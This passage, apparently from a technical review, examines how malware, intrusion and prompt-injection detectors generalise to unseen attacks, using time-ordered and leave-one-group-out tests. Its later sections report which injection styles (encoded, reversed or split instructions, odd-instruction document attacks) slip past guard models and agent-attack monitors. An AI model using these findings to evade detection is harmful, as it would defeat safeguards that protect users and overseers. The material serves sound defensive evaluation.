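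But the collection is not a random sample. Joyce and colleagues took files from reports that 14 security organisations published between January 2016 and January 2021. They kept only reports with detailed technical analysis, and usually left out lists of 50 or more files. Some of the organisations had a narrow focus. CISA, for example, wrote almost exclusively about state-sponsored malware. The team says the collection reflects what such organisations consider most important rather than what a defender meets on an average day.

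These choices could bias the estimate either way. Analysts like to write about new malware and often publish only a few files from each family, which produces more singletons than everyday malware would. On the other hand, the sample ends in January 2021, so it excludes families invented since, as well as malware that nobody has found. The families are also not independent, since some are variants of one another and 151 of them trace back to 42 attackers or campaigns.

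Attackers' choices are a more serious problem because they are not random draws. A criminal group with one new tool may use it in every intrusion, so every attack on its victims comes from an unseen family, even if new families are rare on average. An attacker who can test files against a detector will keep the ones that get through, so a low average rate of novelty doesn't protect against that attacker either.

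### Predictions that experiments can test

In theory, gains from diversity should diminish. If the number of families or generators increases while the total number of training items stays constant, error on unseen families or generators should fall quickly at first and then more slowly. Researchers have measured a power law of this general kind for speech deepfake detectors. Its exponent need not match the one in the 1/√N formula, because that formula only sets a limit.

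A new data source should also help most when it resembles the attacks the model will encounter, while near-copies of attack families already in the training data should add little. A source whose labels conflict with the others may even make the model worse. Researchers can test the effect of similarity by measuring how far each held-out group is from the training data and checking whether detection is lower for more distant groups.

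Training on any number of past domains doesn't guarantee that a system will detect an attack chosen because it is unlike anything in the training data. Experiments with attackers who choose this way can reveal gaps in a diverse training set. If they fail, the result holds only for the people and methods tested, since other attackers may still find a gap.

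## Tests on attacks that appeared later

A later-period, or time-ordered, test trains a model on data up to a cut-off date and tests it on data from afterwards, which imitates detecting future attacks. Testing laboratories do something similar when they withhold updates from antivirus products and try newer malware on them. Most of the theory assumes that future attacks come from the same pool as past ones. Later-period tests don't rely on this assumption, because the test data include whatever changes occurred.

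### How to build the test

Date order alone doesn't make a test fair. Published Android malware detectors had scored up to 0.99 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, when Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that such scores were inflated. They proposed three rules:

- Every training item must be older than every test item. A random split breaks this rule and usually gives the model at least one member of each malware family, which makes the other members easier to recognise.
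- Benign and malicious items must come from the same period. If the malware is older than the benign apps, a model can tell them apart by Android functions that didn't exist when attackers wrote the malware.
- The test must contain a realistic share of malware. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8% of apps, and the team settled on 10%.

Testing on later apps can still give misleading results if the data contains an unrealistic share of malware. Two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 on later apps when malware made up 90% of both the training and test data, but 0.58 and 0.32 when it made up 10% of both. The higher scores mean very little, because a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the test set with 90% malware.

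To summarise how a detector decays, the team calculates F1 for each month of the test period and takes the area under the resulting curve, which they call AUT, for "area under time". For N months,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, over each pair of consecutive months, of (F1 in the earlier month + F1 in the later month)/2.

AUT is the average height of the curve, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector whose F1 falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 has an AUT of 0.6, and so does one that stays at 0.6 throughout. A team that plans to retrain every few months would prefer the detector that starts at 0.9, so it should look at the curve as well as the average.

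### What happened to the published scores

Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to 129,728 apps dated January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive. They called an app malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the archive, and this probably made the task easier. They trained on the apps from 2014 and tested on those from the following 24 months.

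They tested three detectors from earlier research. Drebin examines features such as an app's permissions and the system functions it calls. MaMaDroid models which functions call which others. The third is a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

Under ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the apps randomly into ten groups and tests each group once, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. In the time-ordered test, Drebin's AUT was 0.58, MaMaDroid's was 0.32, and the neural network's was 0.64. A buyer relying on the best scores in the original papers would have chosen MaMaDroid, which did worst on later apps.

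Most of the decay came from missed malware. Averaged over the two years, Drebin had a precision of 0.75 but a detection rate of 0.48, and MaMaDroid had a precision of 0.77 but a detection rate of 0.20. An operator watching the alarms would therefore have had little warning of the missed malware, as in the worked example of a million events a day.

The team also tried raising the share of malware in the training data, which makes a model more likely to flag an app. When the share rose from 10% to 50%, MaMaDroid's AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but its false positives rose from 274 to 4,160 (from about 0.4% to 6% of the benign test apps). Some operators may accept that trade-off, but the higher AUT doesn't show better detection at the same false-positive rate.

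The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) increased the dataset to 259,230 apps and the test period to four years. Drebin scored 0.85 under cross-validation and the neural network scored 0.84, but their AUTs over the 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49. The neural network no longer had the advantage it had in the first study.

The longer test also shows that decay can be uneven. Drebin averaged 0.75 in the first three months, 0.31 at the start of the third year, 0.55 late in the fourth year and 0.14 in the final three months. A single short test could have given very different results depending on when it was run.

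Kan and colleagues found less drift in other file types. A Windows detector trained on three months of 2017 data had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, and a PDF detector scored 0.97 over ten weeks. They suggest that Windows and PDF malware changes more slowly, but the tests may also have been easier. Files counted as malware in the Windows test only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged them, which leaves out malware that most products miss. For the PDF detector, ten weeks is a short time to observe drift.

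### Twelve years of Android malware

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year as a baseline test. The table shows their results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees.

| Test period | F1 | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
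|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 98% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 49% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 36% | 1.3% |

The F1 scores call for caution because the dataset doesn't have a realistic share of malware. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps each year but found only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025, compared with 41,648 for 2022. They also averaged the results by year, so the 23 malicious apps from 2025 count as much as the 41,648 from 2022. Detection and false-positive rates don't depend on the share of malware, but they have the same averaging problem. The large drop by 2016–2017 is better evidence of drift because both years have more than 20,000 malicious apps.

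In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied inputs slow the decay. For each of 858,859 apps, they recorded the contents of its files, its behaviour when run and the structure of its function calls. They trained detectors only on apps from 2013. A LightGBM detector using file contents scored 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016–2017 and 0.36 on those from 2018–2025.

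Combining the types of input raised the score for 2018–2025 to 0.48 but didn't raise it for 2016–2017. Even the 0.48 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several combinations and reported the best one for each model and period. Someone choosing a combination in 2013 wouldn't have known which would score best.

By Kamol and colleagues' measure, benign apps changed more from their 2013 starting point than malware did. A developer who adds only new malware families to the training data would miss this change.

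Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, converted Windows programs back into C code and asked language models to classify them. Fine-tuning on malicious and benign examples helped considerably, but the fine-tuned model, too, performed notably worse on newer malware.

### New families in EMBER2024

None of these Android results includes a separate score for malware families that first appeared after training. The EMBER2024 dataset makes it possible to calculate one, though over a shorter period. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12 weeks. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 94.5% of the malware in the test.

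They then ran two harder tests, both with the same 303,000 benign files from those 12 weeks. One added the 2,709 malicious files from the 75 families absent from training. The other added 6,315 files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged at first, but that counted as malware because enough products flagged them on a later scan.

The scores are PR AUCs, which average precision over all possible detection rates. A detector that guesses at random gets a score about equal to the share of test files that are malicious.

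| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of test files | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malware from the 12 weeks | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Files that antivirus products first missed | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families. They may well be right, but the drop from 0.997 to 0.899 doesn't prove it, because the share of malware also changed. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector wrongly flags about 3,030 benign files. If it also catches 94.5% of malware, 99% of its alarms are real when the test includes 303,000 malicious files, but only 46% are real when it includes 2,709, even though the detector is no worse at recognising malware. A fairer comparison would test 2,709 files from old families against the same benign files.

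The files that antivirus products first missed were clearly harder for the model to detect. They made up a larger share of their test than the new families did of theirs, which should have raised the score, but the score was far lower. Ordinary AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of malware, also fell from 0.997 to 0.954. However, these files come from all 64 weeks of collection, so many are no newer than the training data. The test therefore measures how well the model detects evasive malware, whether or not it belongs to a new family.

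EMBER2024 also includes a small comparison of broad and narrow training. For every file format, a model trained only on that format had a higher AUC on the first-missed files than a model trained on all six formats. For PDFs, the AUCs were 0.91 and 0.78, respectively. The models used the same settings, so the broad model had to cover six formats with the same number of decision trees that each narrow model used for one. Adding unrelated kinds of data can evidently use up capacity that a detector needs for its main job.

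### What a time split combines and conceals

A time split measures the combined effect of new malware families, new versions of old ones, changes in benign software and changes in what data people collect. An operator needs to know this combined effect to estimate how long a model will last, but a developer can't determine from it which change caused a decline in performance.

One way to separate the changes is to keep the list of families fixed. *AndroTruth* (2025) describes a test in which models train on earlier Android malware and then classify later samples by family, with every family already present in the training data. Performance was substantially worse than under a random split. For one of the two models, F1 averaged across families was 0.43 when the training data stopped at 2020 and 0.62 when it stopped at 2022. The result suggests that considerable drift can occur even without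 new families, although naming a family is a different task from detecting malware.

A model can also score well on later data while missing every file from new malware families. In EMBER2024, the 2,709 files from new families make up only 0.9% of the malware in the 12-week test. The model's overall detection rate was 94.5%. It could have reached that rate by missing all the files from new families and catching 95.3% of the rest, or by catching all of them and 94.4% of the rest.

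The true share of new malware is probably above 0.9%, because the 75 families include only those with at least ten test files, and about 16% of the dataset's malicious files have no family label. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each week but not between weeks, so some test files may be nearly identical to training files.

### Malware rewritten by language models

Language models could speed up drift by producing new versions of old malware with little effort. *LLMalMorph* (2025) tests this with the source code of ten malicious programs, including the ransomware Conti and Babuk. A language model rewrites parts of the code, and the researchers submit the resulting variants to antivirus products and machine-learning classifiers. They also check that each variant still works, because a broken program can escape detection without being a threat, and measure how much human effort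 the rewriting takes. VirusTotal's detection rates for the original programs ranged from 59% to 83%.

These variants are meant to do the same things as the originals, so they are closer to altered attacks than to new families. A time-ordered test would eventually include malware that language models wrote from scratch, if someone collected it, but identifying its effect would require labels that datasets may not have. EMBER2024, for example, records properties such as a file's family, behaviour and threat group, but not whether a language model wrote its code.

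### Retraining and active learning

The usual remedy for drift is to update the model with recent data. Most of the work is in labelling, since somebody has to analyse each new file or run it in an isolated environment. Active learning reduces this work by choosing which files to label. In the version that Pendlebury and colleagues tested, the model scores each month's new apps, analysts label those with the least certain scores, and the team retrains the model with those apps included.

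| Apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps (709) gave Drebin about half the improvement of full retraining, and labelling 10% gave about nine tenths. According to an earlier estimate the team cites, an average company can label 80 items a day. At that rate, labelling 709 apps would take about nine days, and labelling all of them would take about 900 days.

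The extra apps must have helped mainly because they were new and well chosen, since adding 709 apps to the original training set of about 57,700 increased it by only 1.2%. Another 709 apps from 2014 would be very unlikely to have had the same effect, although the study didn't test this.

Over the four years of the extended study, labelling 1% of the apps raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.63, and labelling all of them raised it to 0.79. Kamol and colleagues tested two updating methods on their longer dataset, with 400 labels a month. When they used file contents, one method scored 0.71 for 2018–2025 and the other scored 0.21.

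Teams can reduce the labelling further by letting the model label some files itself. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) first have experts label a few informative files. They then retrain the model and accept its labels for files on which it is very confident. On Android and Windows data, this method performed about as well as retraining with only expert labels, and it needed up to 90% fewer of them.

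If the model confidently mistook a new malware family for benign software, it would add those files to its training data with the wrong label and become more confident in its mistake. Minnei and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels can spread this way, so they have the experts label files first. The *ADAPT* paper says that its method, which also uses a model's own labels, can delay drift but that expert labels may eventually become necessary.

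Retraining experiments may also assume that correct labels arrive sooner than they do. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Their monthly updates therefore used labels that a real team might not have had at the time. A team that relied on immediate antivirus verdicts would have labelled as benign all 6,315 EMBER2024 files that antivirus products initially missed.

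### Retraining compared with one-off diversity

Over periods of years, these studies support retraining over any training set that is collected once and never updated. Drebin was trained on a sample of a whole year's apps from several app stores, and its detection still fell sharply. A training set collected in 2014 could not include Android functions or malware techniques introduced in 2016. Retraining can add both, along with new benign apps.

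The comparison isn't quite fair to one-off diversity, because none of these studies tested whether a frozen model decays more slowly when its initial training data is more diverse. Varying the number of malware families in the training data is a more direct test. Retraining also can't fully replace diversity, because a retrained model learns about a new family only after somebody has found and labelled examples of it. Until then, any chance of detecting that family depends on what the model learned from older ones.

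Retraining can reduce diversity if a team discards its old data. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes two common ways to update a detector: training a new model on all available data, or continuing to train the existing model on the new labels. Haque and colleagues warn that training only on recent data often makes a model forget what it learned, while retraining on everything takes more computation as the collection grows. One compromise is to keep a small sample of older files and mix it into each update.

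## Tests that leave out whole attack families, datasets or networks

A test on later data measures the effect of new attack families together with other changes over time. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar attacks, researchers can leave each group out of training in turn and test the model on it, as Zaro did with six attack families. This leave-one-group-out test doesn't require dated data or waiting for new attacks to appear. However, the attacks are new only to the model, since someone had to know about them to include them in the collection.

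### The procedure

Suppose the data fall into K groups.

1. Set aside one group, along with some benign items that the model will not see in training either.
2. Train a new model from scratch on the other K − 1 groups. Every step that learns from data, such as selecting or rescaling features, uses only those groups.
3. Choose the alarm threshold from benign items in the remaining groups, for example the score that 1% of them exceed.
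4. Run the model on the group set aside, without changing the model or the threshold, and record the detection rate and the false-positive rate.
5. Put the group back and repeat with the next one, until each group has been left out once.
6. Report the result for every group as well as the average.

This method requires K training runs instead of one. Fomin left out prompt datasets in this way and needed only minutes for each simple classifier, but warns that repeated training could be prohibitive for models that take longer to train.

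### What counts as a group

The choice of group determines which question the test answers.

| Group left out | New to the model | Usually still familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Attack family | The code or technique of the attack | Benign activity, recording tools, environment |
| Dataset | The source, its formatting and its labelling | Attack types that other datasets also contain |
| Network | Devices, benign traffic, often the attacks too | Only the features that both networks record |

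A new dataset doesn't necessarily contain new attacks. Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of requests for harmful content. The detector caught 71% of these requests when Fomin left one of the two datasets out of training, and 45% when Fomin left out both. For jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and for instructions hidden in documents, leaving out the whole category caused a drop only about one point larger than leaving out one dataset at a time.

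Tests that leave out attack families can also fail to show that a detector depends on its environment. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,047 sessions of AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use software tools. The researchers recorded each agent's messages and what its programs asked the operating system to do, such as opening a file. They sorted the attacks into seven families and left out each in turn, together with benign sessions from the same hosts, so that the environment would be unfamiliar too. The best detector of each of the four types they tried had an average AUC between 0.81 and 0.92, well above chance.

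All these sessions used the same agent program, Claude Code. The team then recorded 592 more with a different agent and tested the detectors on attack families included in their training data. The TabPFN detector, which had scored 0.87 on left-out families, scored 0.66. The team traced the drop to a single feature, the number of file paths in the temporary-files folder. Claude Code always writes there, but the other agent didn't in 57% of its sessions. No test that left out attack families could have exposed this weakness, because the team had recorded every family with Claude Code. The other three types of detector scored between 0.84 and 0.998 on the new agent.

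### How a left-out group can leak back in

The simplest leak is a prompt that appears in more than one dataset. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Leaving out one dataset doesn't keep these prompts out of training, because another dataset still contains them, so the detector's false-positive rate probably looks slightly lower than it should. Detection rates are unaffected because no malicious prompt had a copy in another dataset. It is safer to search the whole collection for near-copies before splitting it and to keep each set of copies within one group.

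Shared templates have a similar effect even when no two items are identical. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) used 5,441 synthetic prompts built from a small stock of task descriptions, documents and instructions. Akhi held back a random tenth of the training pool for testing, and 70% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

Choosing the threshold that works best on the left-out group also leaks information, because it uses that group's labels. The resulting score is for a detector that nobody could have set up in advance. In Fomin's study, the best threshold varied widely between left-out datasets, so the main results use fixed thresholds. At 0.5, the detector caught 67% of instructions hidden in documents and flagged 6.8% of benign prompts. At 0.9, it caught 53% and flagged 3.7%.

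Reusing the left-out groups to choose a detector is a harder mistake to notice. A team that compares several versions on those groups and keeps the best commits the biased parameter selection that Arp and colleagues describe, even though no version trained on the group it was tested on. The choice of version can matter a lot. Fomin's detector reads the internal activity of a language model, and its average accuracy ranged from 72% to 82% depending on which of seven points it read. Fomin kept a conventional reading point for the main language model instead of the best-scoring one, but chose the point with the highest held-out accuracy for three others, so the held-out results for those three are probably a little too good. A team can avoid this by leaving out a second group within the training data and tuning on that, or by setting a few groups aside until all the choices are final.

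### Eighteen prompt datasets

Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* is the most thorough test of this kind for malicious-prompt detectors. It uses 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets, leaving 17 groups. The detector runs each prompt through a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, then uses logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs, converted to a probability) to classify the prompt from the numbers in the model's final layer.

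This is the detector whose AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. With three other language models in place of Llama, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a closer comparison. The table's middle column gives accuracy when training included the rest of the dataset, and the last column gives accuracy when training included none of it.

| Dataset | Same source in training | Whole dataset left out |
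|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (overrides and political bias) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples, so small differences mean little, but four of the six gaps are between 16 and 26 points. The detector wrongly flagged 17% of the Enron emails as attacks when it was trained without them.

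These accuracies are stronger evidence than the headline AUC of 0.912. Fomin computed that AUC by pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each classifier ranks its own prompts well, so part of the 8.4-point drop may come from the pooling. The accuracies don't mix scores this way, but they do depend on the fixed threshold.

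Results also varied by language model in ways that the random-split test did not show. InjecAgent is a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. When it was left out of training, the detector built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 99% of the InjecAgent attacks and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, though both had scored at least 0.996 under the random split.

Fomin tested whether the datasets were recognisable by training a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally standing for one concept.

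Fomin then measured how far the attack detector's features depended on particular datasets. Each feature has a weight in the classifier, and Fomin recalculated the weights with each dataset left out:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight with that dataset left out) / (weight with all datasets).

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all datasets included and never drops below 1.9 when one is left out, its retention is 0.95, so it doesn't depend much on any one dataset. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to 0.06, retention is 0.03, so nearly all of the weight depended on that dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts with Llama and 44% with Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and for Llama the share ranges from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

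Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama detector changed its pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the drop in performance.

Seven standard remedies also failed, changing the overall held-out score by between -1.75 and +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, deleting the shortcut features, and penalising the model when a second classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the data that best identified the source. This raised accuracy on one email dataset by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, which suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better tuning might help, though the failures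 are consistent with the theoretical limits on invariant learning.

### Guard models and withheld attack types

Akhi's experiment separates new attack types from new wording more cleanly than Fomin's. Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, which classified every prompt in the random split correctly. A harder test used documents, instructions and three attack types that were absent from training. The new attack types were instructions disguised by encoding or reversing the text, instructions split into pieces for the target model to join, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on this test, where flagging every prompt would have scored 66.0%.

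In a repeat of the experiment, the detector missed only attacks of withheld types. It caught all 323 attacks of familiar types, so the new wording did not cause the misses. Among the withheld types, it caught 88% of the split instructions but only 18% of the disguised ones. The test had 300 disguised attacks and 180 split ones, so the overall accuracy partly depends on how many of each Akhi chose to write.

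More data of the same kind didn't help, since a quarter of the training set gave about the same accuracy as the whole. Adding 24 disguised and split attacks raised accuracy from 67% to 97% on a test made up of the remaining attacks of those two types and the benign prompts. But Akhi then tested harmless prompts in similar disguises, and the share that the detector classified correctly fell from 92% to 9%. All 24 new examples were attacks, and the training data contained no harmless encoded text, so the detector learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack.

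Whether an attack type is unseen depends on the model's training data. ProtectAI v2, a published detector that Akhi did not retrain, caught all 300 disguised attacks, probably because its training data included similar ones. It caught only about 80% of the types on which Akhi's detector was perfect.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 as released. Here too, the detectors' training data may have included any of the attacks, so this isn't a true leave-one-group-out test. It is still useful because Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in one public dataset, then kept it fixed while testing other kinds of attack.

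The three detectors' miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. All three caught at least 86% of jailbreaks, but they missed 69%, 69% and 97% of attacks in which a document instructed the target model to do something odd but not obviously harmful, such as replying in emoji or in code. ProtectAI v2, when set to flag 1% of benign prompts, flagged 40% of benign documents.

Biswas emphasises that the detectors classified the attacks they missed as benign with an average confidence of at least 0.99. Much of that confidence follows from the thresholds. The highest of the three was 0.028, so any missed attack had an attack score below that, and the detector's confidence that it was benign had to be above 0.972. The finding is still a practical warning against treating a low score as proof of safety.

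Lowering a detector's threshold can sometimes fix a poor detection rate. For a fourth detector, Biswas asked a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether each input contained an injected instruction. It ranked the odd-instruction attacks fairly well, with an AUC of 0.909, but missed 80.5% of them. It also flagged only 0.1% of benign documents, a tenth of the intended rate. The threshold was too strict for documents, and an operator could lower it using a sample of ordinary documents, without any examples of the new attacks. Changing the threshold would not fix ProtectAI v2, whose AUC on the same attacks was 0.42, worse than chance.

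### Moving an intrusion detector to another network

The steepest drops come from network intrusion detection, where researchers train a model on traffic from one network and test it on another. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial device traffic. All four had an F1 of about 0.97 on traffic held out from the same dataset. On two other networks, tested with realistic shares of attacks, F1 was 0.18 to 0.28 for Gotham and 0.09 to 0.13 for WUSTL.

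All four models scored lower than a program that simply flagged all the WUSTL traffic as attacks. Attacks make up 7.3% of that traffic, so such a program would score 0.14. One of the models, a decision tree, caught 98% of the attacks, but its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 99% of the benign traffic.

Hakim and colleagues had tried to prevent a known shortcut. They cite earlier work in which a classifier did well on a popular benchmark using only the destination port, a number that directs traffic to a particular service on a device. They therefore replaced port numbers with four broad categories, but the shortcut remained because the models came to rely on the categories. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of any destination port. In Edge-IIoTset, 40.5% of the attack traffic has no destination port, compared with 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in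 WUSTL.

They also report that the sampling method can reverse which network looks harder, since every model scored higher on WUSTL than on Gotham with balanced samples. But the reported precision, detection rate and accuracy imply that attacks made up about 37% of the "balanced" WUSTL sample and only 10% of the Gotham one. This makes the two F1 scores not comparable and may explain the reversal more simply.

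Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, did the same in both directions with two other public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was 95.1% accurate within UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% within TON_IoT. Its accuracy fell to 38.1% when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, and to 39.5% in the other direction.

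The published figures imply that the model flagged 38% of attacks and about 62% of benign records in TON_IoT, and 53% of attacks and 84% of benign records in UNSW-NB15. This is worse than a model that had learned nothing useful, which would flag both at about the same rate. Features that pointed to an attack in one dataset must have pointed to benign traffic in the other, which is the reversal that theorists warn about. A mismatch in how the datasets code protocols and services as numbers could produce the same result.

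A logistic regression trained on UNSW-NB15 flagged nearly every record in TON_IoT as an attack. It was 77.8% accurate only because about 78% of those records are attacks.

Neither study isolates the effect of a new network, because the datasets record different features. Hossain and colleagues could therefore use only seven features in the cross-network tests, although they had used the full set within each dataset. WUSTL does not record the flags that mark the start and end of a connection, so Hakim and colleagues filled those columns with zeros. Some of the drop must come from these differences in recording.

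Faults in the benchmarks make these results harder to interpret. Besides the port shortcut, Hakim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which four classifiers were nearly perfect within each of several office-network datasets but no better than chance when trained on one and tested on another. The researchers blamed anomalies specific to each dataset, so the high scores within a dataset may be as misleading as the low scores between datasets. Hakim and colleagues also cite a study in which F1 fell by up to 30 points between industrial datasets even after the researchers had removed addresses and ports, so ports can't be the whole explanation.

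Adding a little local data sometimes helped. After Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 labelled records from Gotham to the decision tree's training data, its F1 on Gotham rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One of the neural networks didn't improve with any amount of Gotham data they tried.

### Left-out attacks that detectors still caught

Some detectors lose little accuracy when a group is left out of training. PP3D is a browser extension that looks for pages designed to manipulate people, such as fake virus warnings, bogus software downloads and false prize draws. In *PP3D*, King, Ozen and colleagues (2025) collected 7,012 screenshots of such pages and grouped them into 74 campaigns, each with its own look and story. They left ten campaigns out of training, one at a time. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model caught 99.3% of the left-out pages overall and at least 99% in each left-out campaign.

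Months after gathering the training data, the team collected 137 pages from ten previously unseen campaigns. The model caught all but three (97.8%). This is one of the few cases where a left-out result can be compared with performance on attacks found afterwards, and the two agree closely. It doesn't show that leaving out campaigns is the better test, though, because a random split had also given a detection rate above 99%.

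A classifier has also detected processor attacks that were missing from its training data. In a side-channel attack, a program learns another program's secrets from side effects, such as how quickly the processor's short-term memory responds. In *PerSpectron*, Mirbagher-Ajorpaz, Pokam and colleagues (2020) trained a very simple classifier on 106 counters inside a simulated processor, which track events such as delays and wrongly guessed instructions. When they kept an attack called SpectreV2 out of training, the classifier still detected it 91% of the time. It also detected CacheOut 94% of the time, although other researchers disclosed that attack only after the team had developed PerSpectron.

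In both cases, the attack can't work without producing the evidence the detector uses. A fake virus warning has to alarm the person who sees it, so its maker can't leave out the alarming picture and text. PP3D reads both from the screen instead of from the page's code, where they are easy to hide. A side-channel attack has to disturb the processor to read anything from it. When Mirbagher-Ajorpaz and colleagues slowed down a Spectre attack to make it less conspicuous, the classifier still detected it at a quarter of its normal speed, and below that speed the attack no longer leaked data. By contrast, an attacker can change every character of Akhi's disguised instructions and keep their meaning.

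The left-out attacks also resembled some of the training attacks. PP3D's collection includes 29 campaigns of fake software downloads, so leaving one out still left 28. CacheOut and SpectreV2 both pass on the stolen data through Flush+Reload, which was among the training attacks. Mirbagher-Ajorpaz and colleagues tried to allow for this by using different techniques in training and testing. Even so, the left-out groups differed less from the training data than a new network does when an intrusion detector is tested on it.

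The benign data may have made both tasks easier too. PP3D's benign pages came from lists of popular and randomly chosen websites, while most of the attack pages came from crawls of sites that carry low-quality advertising. Few ordinary home pages look like a prize draw, and some of the false alarms came from those that do. PerSpectron's benign programs were a standard set of computing benchmarks, which lacks much of the variety of the software on an ordinary computer.

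King and colleagues also chose PP3D's settings using pages sampled from the whole collection, including campaigns that they later left out. Although the model succeeded on new campaigns, it was still vulnerable to deliberate tampering. When the team added slightly noticeable noise to the screenshots and distorted the text, detection fell to 56%, and they had to retrain the model on altered pages to restore it.

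### Choosing families to make a harder test

Malware researchers have the opposite problem when a benchmark is so easy that every good detector scores above 99%. A better detector can then raise the score only slightly, and a public dataset may be too small to reveal the difference. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) devised a way to choose training and test families to give the test a desired difficulty.

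They started with 184 families of Windows malware, each with 10,000 files. For each family they trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, on that family and an equal number of benign files. They then tested it on all 184 families. The results fill a table with 184 rows and 184 columns, in which each entry is the detection rate on one family after training on another. A search then picks families from the table:

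1. Choose a target detection rate: 0.9 for an easy test, 0.5 for a medium one or 0.25 for a hard one.
2. List the pairs of training and test families whose entry is within 0.05 of the target.
3. Draw a pair at random. Keep it only if both families are unused and the new entries that it creates, with every family already chosen for the other side, are also close to the target.
4. Continue until there are ten training families and ten different test families. If the search gets stuck after 1,000 attempts, allow entries a further 0.05 from the target.

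The team made ten splits at each level and tried four detectors on them.

| Detector | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte sequences | 94.9% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 58.5% |
| MalConv | 91.1% | 85.9% | 63.8% | 44.7% |
| MalConvGCT | 93.3% | 83.4% | 61.5% | 33.5% |
| XGBoost | 99.6% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 72.8% |

Patel and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they describe equal numbers of malicious and benign files, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate. The values below 50% therefore suggest that the table shows detection rates instead.

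The families were chosen using only MalConv, yet the same splits were also hard for XGBoost, a better detector that works from different features. Some pairs of families evidently have little in common however a detector represents them. The harder splits also change the detectors' ranking. MalConvGCT, an extension of MalConv, beats it on the ordinary split but does worse at all three harder levels.

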